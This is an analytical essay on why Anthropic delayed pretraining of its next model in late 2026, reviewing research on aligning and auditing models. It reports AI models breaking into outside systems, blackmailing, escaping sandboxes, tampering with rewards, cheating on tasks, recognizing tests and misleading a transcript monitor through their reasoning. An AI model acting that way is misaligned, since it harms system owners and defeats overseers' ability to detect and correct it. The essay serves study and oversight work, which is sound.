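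Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, which was more troubling for a company about to train another model. The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within its limits and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. They have since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1.

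These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also did severe harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had wrongly described its surroundings the same way when it was on the real internet. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it suspects that flawed training environments contributed.

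### What Anthropic changed in August

Most of the changes Anthropic announced on 31 August were to containment and monitoring. It had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of the riskier reinforcement learning environments. It had also built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to block internet access by default, confirm that every task has a legitimate solution, and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should now instruct the model not to use the internet. Previously, they said it had no internet access.

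Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted the whole industry to slow down predictably and verifiably, and said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

In Anthropic's September tests, the new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. The misuse classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked the three incidents from July. But an older monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. This monitor is itself a Claude model, and Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Misalignment can therefore weaken the monitoring meant to make up for it, so better monitors alone may not be enough.

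### Casar's complaint

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August with questions about the incidents. In its reply on 24 August, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 had correctly identified the danger before convincing itself that it was in a simulation, but maintained that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the behavior. In a second letter, dated 2 September, Casar (2026) called this reply "insufficient". He wrote that nobody outside the company could check the claim about safeguards while Anthropic withheld the logs. He also pointed out that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and he saw nothing to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

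Casar was largely right about detection. Anthropic had admitted on 31 August that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A week after his letter, Anthropic met part of his demand for openness by releasing the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its experiments. He had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, but there was a fourth.

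### The misalignment rating and the outside reviews

The Next Web reported that on 14 August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The assessment covers the period up to 15 July, eight days before the search for incidents began.

The rating estimates the risk of catastrophe, which depends partly on restraints outside the model, so it is not a grade of Claude's alignment. Anthropic argues that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from the misalignment it knows about. If monitoring improved enough, the rating could stay at "low" even for a model with worse dispositions.

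METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of the Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and its authors called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, but that review concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In it, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

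Neither review is an investigation of the break-ins. METR agreed to conduct one, with access to transcripts and staff, for eight weeks at first and longer if both sides wished. It doesn't appear to have published results by early December, so nearly everything known about why Claude broke into those systems comes from Anthropic.

### Did the incidents cause the delay?

After all this, Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay is surprising. His wording, which StanislavKrym quotes, is best read as denying a new event that might have forced the company to stop, such as a theft of weights or another model getting out of control. He had good reason to rule that out, because Anthropic had only just gone public and investors might have taken a sudden delay as a sign that the company was hiding a breach.

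The timing also supports this reading. The July incidents had been public for four months, and Anthropic had kept releasing models since, most recently in November. It did pause some training in direct response to the incidents, but that was in the summer.

The incidents could still have raised the standard for the next model. In September Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment faults could be. It gave the difficulty of testing alignment as one reason to support pacing. By November it had decided that its alignment wasn't good enough for the next generation of models. If the incidents did raise the standard, Anthropic could still truthfully say that they didn't directly cause the delay.

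A sceptic would find this distinction too convenient and say that Anthropic gave in to pressure over the incidents, then described the decision as foresight. OpenAI had already held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and Casar had asked whether Anthropic would do the same until METR finished its review. The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that pressure on the industry had mounted after models appeared to evade human instructions. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, and that its shares jumped on the news. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins had also been more favourable to its models than the evidence supported.

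The sceptic's facts show that Anthropic had reasons to want a delay and to describe it flatteringly. They don't show that any particular incident led to the decision, and the company could hardly have counted on its shares rising. It is more likely that the incidents raised the standard without triggering the decision, because that fits both Amodei's words and the four-month gap. But "proactively" is still a generous description, because Anthropic raised the standard at least partly in reaction to earlier failures. Claude models had broken into outside systems in four incidents, Anthropic's audits had missed the problem, and its newer models still did serious harm in about a third of the simulated runs.

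## How alignment is improved and measured

Anthropic wants to align a model that doesn't exist yet. It has to find out on other models which kinds of training help, then repeat that training on the new one and check whether it worked. Engineers can reuse training data, practice environments and tests, but they can't simply copy an old model's good behavior into new weights. So a method that works on today's models is useful for the delayed one only if there is reason to think it also works on a larger model.

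### Training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to stop him from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looked for training that would prevent this. The work mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data. It used three "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

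The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting the temptation to misbehave in similar situations, but its rate of misbehavior only fell to 15 percent. They then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained why misbehaving would be wrong. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1 percent.

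The most efficient dataset contained no honeypots. In it, a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma they face, and the assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

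The advice data also gave the best results on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. The audit result matters more than the honeypot score, because a developer can lower the score on one test without changing much else. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by training it directly on artificial honeypots. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training examples it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training.

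### Training on documents about the constitution

Kutasov and colleagues think that when a model's alignment training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

So they tried to change the model's expectations about how an AI behaves. They took models that had been through pretraining but not post-training, and trained them on documents written by other models. Some documents discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that act admirably, often in ordinary difficult conversations. A large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail. (The starting rate is higher than Sonnet 4's 22 percent partly because it counts blackmail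 alone.)

A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. The researchers found that models that knew it better also blackmailed less, so the training seems to have taught them more than the text. But the models, even Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Opus 4.5 may have learned facts about a character that it doesn't entirely adopt.

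In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea more directly. They gave models documents about different specifications of good behavior, then put them through identical alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. An example of good behavior usually fits several possible motives, so documents that explain the motive help determine what the model learns from the example.

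It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to Anthropic's next model. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, which is good evidence that they don't work only on small models. But it also made other changes to those models, and the controlled experiments used mainly Sonnet- and Haiku-class models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about larger models.

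The researchers also tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning. In a Haiku-sized model they did, and alignment improved further. However, the researchers chose environments that teach harmlessness, which is the easiest case. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 presumably received this training too, and both broke into real companies' systems.

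### Removing environments that reward cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by rewriting a program's tests so that the program passes. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to cheat again. Impossible tasks are worse, because only cheating earns a reward.

Anthropic tested how much damage this does by training an Opus-class model on 80 of its own environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it), attacked outside infrastructure, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing comparably bad. When there was no obvious grader, the cheating model looked aligned, so ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem.

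The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce severe misalignment. But Anthropic deliberately used a high concentration of bad environments, which it normally tries to remove, so the result doesn't establish that cheating caused the incidents of 2026.

Fixing flawed training environments is laborious. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Engineers discarded three days of reinforcement learning, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. By spring the company was building environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such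 as reward hacking and broken tasks, and used them again only after they were fixed.

Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic had also ordered the freeze because some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

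Developers can add good environments as well as remove bad ones. Anthropic found that adding alignment environments reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Biased reasoning is the fault that let Mythos 5 talk itself out of believing the internet was real. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are also far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

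A repaired environment works just as well for training a larger model, so this work should carry over to the next model better than most other work. But a more capable model may find exploits that its predecessors missed, so an environment that was safe for training Mythos 5 may not be safe for its successor. Anthropic has said that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Letting AI agents search for better training

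AI agents can do some alignment research, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August 2026. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score based on three to five public benchmarks, without ever seeing the test questions. The researchers excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and then tested the leading ones on a benchmark the agents didn't know about.

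The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers addressed. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

The comparison favors the agents because they could revise a method after seeing its score, and the humans couldn't. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. The check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in half of them.

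Chen and colleagues also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by submitting the same model repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although those are tiny by Anthropic's standards. In a separate trial more relevant to the delayed model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the checkpoint's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

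A weaker model can therefore help align a somewhat stronger one, at least against failures that people have already defined and can score. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that same audit, so the real improvement may be smaller than 65 percent. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which the next model will almost certainly undergo. They limit their conclusion to "well-characterized" failures, which seems right.

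### Why good behavior may not carry over

On 3 December, three days after Amodei announced the delay, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The post sets out research priorities, so this is an insider's judgment rather than an experimental result with a measured failure rate.

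In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes much better than direct practice on the test, but there are still plenty of situations where it might fail. Anthropic described some of these in July, in a follow-up to its blackmail research. In new scenarios, agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a person to act on their behalf. Progress on the original blackmail test hadn't eliminated such failures.

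Lindsey's assessment means that even if the next model behaves well in conversations about ethics, Anthropic can't infer that it will behave well in a ten-hour hacking task. The problem may grow with capability, because people will give a more capable model longer and stranger tasks, and more of those tasks will be unlike anything in its alignment training.

### How a developer checks the result

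Behavioral audits are the main tool for measuring alignment. An auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, trying to draw out a particular kind of misbehavior. Another model then scores the conversation. In the audits that Chen and colleagues ran with Petri, an open-source auditing tool, scores ranged from 1 to 10 and depended on the worst thing the tested model did at any point.

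An audit can cover many scenarios with little effort, but its results depend on the auditor. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) note that current auditors often create unrealistic scenarios and largely fail against models trained to resist them. They tried to train a better one on models with planted secret behaviors. Their first two scoring methods led to reward hacking, in which the auditor manufactured alarming findings or announced conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by comparing pairs of investigations and including some models with no planted behavior. After this training, the small Haiku 4.5 matched the larger Opus 4.6 as an auditor.

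Another approach is to give the model a task with no legitimate solution. The right response is to stop and report that the task can't be done within the rules, so a model that "succeeds" must have broken one. Anthropic added several such tests after the 2026 incidents, including tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. These tests are useful because they recreate the pressure that preceded some of the break-ins. The same task would be harmful in training if the grader rewarded success, so engineers must either exclude it from training or reward the model for giving up.

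Both approaches judge a model by what it does and says. Interpretability researchers instead examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first model towards informative descriptions.

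Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Interpretability also gave only weak evidence about Mythos 5's break-in, which suggested that the model's statements sometimes sounded more confident than its internal state.

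Such checks are becoming more necessary. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning will miss more as a result.

Finally, a developer can review how its own staff use the model. Employees give Claude real work, so the records show how it behaves in situations that nobody designed as tests. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report from 9 October on unintended actions that Claude took in evaluations and internal use. Anthropic has also searched 481 million transcripts for further break-ins. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. But a search for internet access won't find a model that falsified a result offline, and reviewers see harm only after the model has done it.

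### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, so developers can make test scenarios more realistic and check the model's activations for signs that it suspects a test without saying so. In their trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues also rejected training methods that made the model more aware of being tested.

Training can make the problem worse, because a model trained on thousands of honeypots may learn to recognize them and pass the next one without being any safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test reduces a developer's ability to detect misalignment "without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Developers usually guard against this by keeping some tests out of training. But a company that repeatedly picks whichever method scores best on one of those tests is gradually optimizing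 for it too.

### Why 1,000 clean runs show little

Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 runs, and a developer tests it 1,000 times. Each run has a 0.9999 chance of being clean, so if the runs are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent.

A model ten times safer would produce a perfect record about 99 percent of the time, so the test hardly distinguishes the two models. The developer would need about 30,000 runs without a serious failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious failure was below one in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a model given a million tasks a day would still fail seriously 100 times a day.

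These numbers are realistic. In its first search, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 96 percent chance of containing no break-ins. The rate must have been higher among the runs in which the model could reach the internet, but nobody knew at the time which runs those were.

Auditors can do much better than random sampling if they know what triggers a failure. Mythos 5 broke into an outside system in only one known run of Anthropic's tests, but it did severe harm in most runs of a simulation that Anthropic built afterwards. The behavior was rare mainly because the situation that triggered it was rare. A few dozen runs of the right test would have exposed it, but Anthropic only learned which test to run from the incident. Developers have to guess at the triggers of failures that nobody has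 seen yet, or run a great many tests.

### What six weeks could deliver

The April freeze suggests that six weeks is enough for another serious cleanup of the reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic rebuilt the whole system in about a month, and it now has better tools for finding flaws. It could tighten the rules for dismissing warnings, repair or remove the flagged environments, and check samples by hand.

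Anthropic could also realistically build better tests. It started looking for break-ins on 23 July, and by 9 September, about seven weeks later, it had replayed the incidents, built simulations of them and tested newer models. It could use a similar period to design tasks around failures it hasn't seen yet, and run them often enough to detect behavior that appears once in several thousand attempts. Meanwhile, AI agents could try out new training data on existing models, since the search on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint took only about 60 hours.

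Six weeks is very unlikely to be enough to solve the generalization problem. Anthropic took about six months, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, to develop and apply the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, and models released after that still misbehaved in situations the company hadn't foreseen. Lindsey's team calls work that should pay off in 6 to 18 months medium-term. By January Anthropic could have cleaner environments and a better chance of noticing when its training has failed, but it probably still couldn't predict how the new model will behave in situations it has never trained or tested for.

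## Why the safeguards are wanted before pretraining starts

AI companies usually add safeguards to models that already exist. Anthropic says its policy is to add protections when models reach certain capability thresholds, and its August Risk Report covers a separate review before staff start using a new model internally. Pretraining of the delayed model hasn't started, so it has no capabilities to measure and nobody can use it.

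Amodei nevertheless made training itself conditional on a higher standard. The nearest precedents are from the summer, when Anthropic paused some training for several weeks and, Nolan reported, OpenAI paused some of its own for two weeks. But both companies were reacting to models that had taken harmful actions. A model only predicts text during pretraining and can't act, so Anthropic must have a different reason for delaying this run.

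### Securing the cluster first

The passage announcing the delay says that Anthropic wants to protect the weights better, but not why it has to do this before the run starts. The most natural argument goes like this:

1. A pretraining run produces checkpoints worth stealing well before it ends.
2. Those checkpoints sit on the training cluster and its storage.
3. Some of the protections Anthropic wants are hard to add to a cluster in use.
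4. So Anthropic has to secure the cluster before it starts the run.

Anthropic has stated only a small part of its reasons for this, and the rest are inferred. It says it is building highly restricted clusters for training sensitive models as well as for running them, so it evidently thinks a model needs protection during training.

Checkpoints are clearly kept close to the chips, since engineers need them there to resume a run after a failure. It is less obvious that early checkpoints are valuable, or that protection can't wait.

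### How much an early checkpoint is worth

A checkpoint from the first days of a training run is nearly worthless. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends protecting every stage of training in principle, but describes post-trained weights as attackers' likely first target.

Suppose the next model's pretraining takes 12 weeks and uses four times as much computation as its predecessor's. After three weeks, the new model has used as much computation as the old one did in its entire pretraining. If the new training methods are also more efficient, it catches up sooner. A checkpoint from that point would still be somewhat worse than a finished model, because developers end a run by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, but a thief could do that last part at a fraction of the cost of the full run.

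Someone who stole a checkpoint during pretraining would have a text predictor that still needs post-training. A company that already collects Claude's answers for distillation would have a head start on that work, and the stolen checkpoint would give it an excellent base model.

But in this example, Anthropic could start the run and finish securing the cluster during the first three weeks. So the value of early checkpoints is a rather weak reason to postpone the run, although it is a reason to finish the security work quickly.

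A better reason is that a spy who plants malicious code on a poorly defended cluster in November can wait and steal the finished weights in February. If Anthropic tightened its defenses in December, it would also have to find the code that was already there. Before a run starts, engineers can wipe the machines and install only software they trust.

An intruder could also sabotage the model by altering the training data or the weights early in a run. This might give the model a hidden behavior that later security improvements wouldn't remove. Anthropic would have to discard every checkpoint saved since the break-in, and it might never learn when the break-in happened.

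### Whether protection could wait until the run is under way

Engineers can add some protections even during training, such as shortening the list of people with access, requiring a second approver or lowering the cap on outgoing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, notes that developers could make some security improvements relatively quickly, but closing the gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities.

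The slower measures are the ones that interfere with a training run. Replacing outside software that the training code depends on can slightly change the results of its arithmetic, and if training then becomes unstable, engineers won't know whether the model or the new software is the cause. Moving to an isolated network means rebuilding the connections that feed data to the chips. Engineers could stop at a checkpoint, make either change and resume, but they would have to move the old checkpoints into the new cluster and trust that nobody had already copied or altered them.

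*CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to hide weights in the memory of chips that serve customers, says that training clusters tend to be more uniform and tightly controlled than serving systems. Customers' requests go to many different sites, including rented machines, and the same weights stay there for a long time. A model in service is therefore probably easier to steal than one in training, which weakens the case for delaying the run. But a uniform cluster with no customers is also the easiest place to impose strict controls, provided the operator does so before the machines are busy.

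The likelihood of such a theft is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025, though a competent intelligence service would try to keep a successful theft secret. If Anthropic is worried about that kind of attacker, it makes sense to delay a run for isolated clusters and in-house software, but little sense to delay it for an access list.

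### Why the alignment reason is harder to explain

Anthropic does most of its alignment training after pretraining. It could have started the run in November and repaired its reinforcement learning environments over the following weeks, before post-training began, without making the model any worse.

So alignment justifies a later start only if the pretraining run determines something that Anthropic can't easily change afterwards, creates a danger that it couldn't contain later, or uses people and chips that alignment work needs. There is some support for each reason.

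### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Anthropic has itself stated one link between the safeguards and pretraining: it is using the delay to clean up its pretraining data. It hasn't said what it is removing. It may be removing leaked test answers or transcripts from flawed environments, but recent research suggests another candidate, text about how AIs behave. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model that has read a lot about rogue AI may fall back on behaving that way.

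In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model read about 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer and better material in a final stage called midtraining. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options each and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to itself.

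| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios that the added documents covered | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. The ones about aligned AI often described an AI that considered the bad option and rejected it. These documents helped much more than filtering did. They helped just as much on scenarios they didn't cover, so the model hadn't simply memorized the right answers.

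The effect also persisted after post-training. After identical post-training, and with instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about aligned AI.

The results for documents about misaligned AI fit the theory less well. These documents made no difference on the scenarios they didn't cover, and after post-training the model trained on them was better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues also used small models trained without reinforcement learning and tested them on two-way choices, which is very different from an agent spending hours trying to break into a network.

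### Whether the data has to be ready at the start

Developers can write the helpful text while the run is under way if it still works when added late, and Tice and colleagues found that it mostly does. When they added the documents only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, the final misalignment rate was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were included throughout, and they used about a tenth as much added text. The documents about Claude's constitution in *Teaching Claude Why* were added after pretraining and also worked.

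A later experiment found the opposite. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. Some of the models were given reflections meant to build an aligned assistant persona. Models that got the reflections from the first token did best at following a constitution and on moral dilemmas about AI risk. Models that got them only in midtraining followed the constitution less well and did no better on the dilemmas than models that never got them.

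Late training on documents is also not a proven substitute at larger scale. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) covers models with up to 110 billion weights and sets of alignment documents with up to 1 billion tokens. In one experiment, the researchers wanted a model to follow a set of rules but demonstrated only some of them. The model learned a rule robustly only if midtraining or post-training included demonstrations of it. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough public evidence to be confident that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

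These results don't settle when to add good text. The studies used different documents and tests, and all the models are much smaller than the one Anthropic is about to train. The timing is clearer for filtering, because a developer can add a document late in a run but can't undo training on one the model has already seen.

Tice and colleagues found filtering less effective than adding text, but thought it could still matter for some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which might help a model detect when it is being monitored. Published alignment tests pose a similar problem. Web text collected in late 2026 will contain many copies of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, along with the transcript of Mythos 5's break-in and months of commentary on it. To keep its next model from learning this material, Anthropic would have to remove it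 before the model is trained on it or start the run again.

This is the best alignment reason for delaying the start, though it's an inference about what "cleaning" means. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 20 hours on 1,000 chips. With 1,000 chips, Anthropic could train about 50 such models one after another in six weeks and compare different mixtures of text before committing to one.

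### Using the new model inside the company

Anthropic's staff use new models long before customers do. SiliconANGLE reported that they relied heavily on an unreleased model, known only as Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. A misaligned model doing this work could leave flaws in the company's code or in its successor's training data.

But Anthropic can keep its staff from using a finished model. It recently limited internal use of one, and the new 14-day wait is another such limit. The danger of internal use is therefore a reason to delay that use, but not pretraining, unless Anthropic doubts that it would restrict the finished model.

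That doubt would be reasonable. By the time a model is finished, the company has paid for it and its rivals may have something similar. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. It would be hard to tell them that an even better model was going unused. A company that expects this pressure might prefer to set its conditions before the model exists.

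A model can also take its first risky actions soon after pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually follows quickly, and the model starts to run code and use tools during that stage. In September, Amodei wanted embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, to help assess the alignment of training pipelines as well as finished models. This suggests he thinks the danger can begin during training, but he did not give internal use as a reason for the delay.

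### Freeing people and chips

A frontier pretraining run occupies many of the people who would otherwise be preparing its data and cluster. The delay makes it easier to spare some of them for the safety and security teams, as Anthropic is now doing. This staffing constraint may account for a good part of the decision. It would also explain why Amodei could name alignment as a reason even though most alignment work happens after pretraining.

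The same reasoning could apply to computing power, but Anthropic hasn't said how it is using the chips it had set aside for the run. It could be using them for alignment experiments. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time to post-train them, as part of a natural cycle. Amodei's statement that the company had planned to start in November counts against this, but nothing Anthropic has published rules it out. If Anthropic is mostly using the chips to make other models more capable, the delay frees people, but not computing power, for alignment work.

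### Why the next model might need a higher standard than the last

Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and its successors without this delay, and it says its safeguards have improved since then. If so, Anthropic needs some reason to think they are no longer good enough.

In September, Amodei argued that a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

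The expected harm from a model is roughly how often it fails seriously multiplied by how much damage each failure does. If the next model could do ten times as much damage when it fails, it would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. A more capable model with the same dispositions as Mythos 5 would therefore be more dangerous. The risk of theft also rises with capability, because a more capable model attracts better-funded thieves.

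Anthropic also cannot assume that the dispositions will stay the same. Its August Risk Report lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". That possibility makes good results on earlier models weaker evidence about a much larger one, and most of the increase in size happens during pretraining.

Amodei's other concern in September was that AI was speeding up its own development. If so, a model Anthropic trains after the usual interval will be a bigger step up than its predecessor was, but the safeguards will have had no more time than usual to improve.

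### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published 25 days before Amodei announced the delay. METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double their pace from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

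METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

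The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

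Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

The unreleased models matter a lot to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Recent internal models make a lasting change more likely.

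METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out roughly what this would require.

Training compute isn't growing faster, so better methods have to supply all the extra progress, and Cotra estimates they would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. This is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported,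 but the agreement may be luck, since the poll was informal and Cotra's model is very simple.

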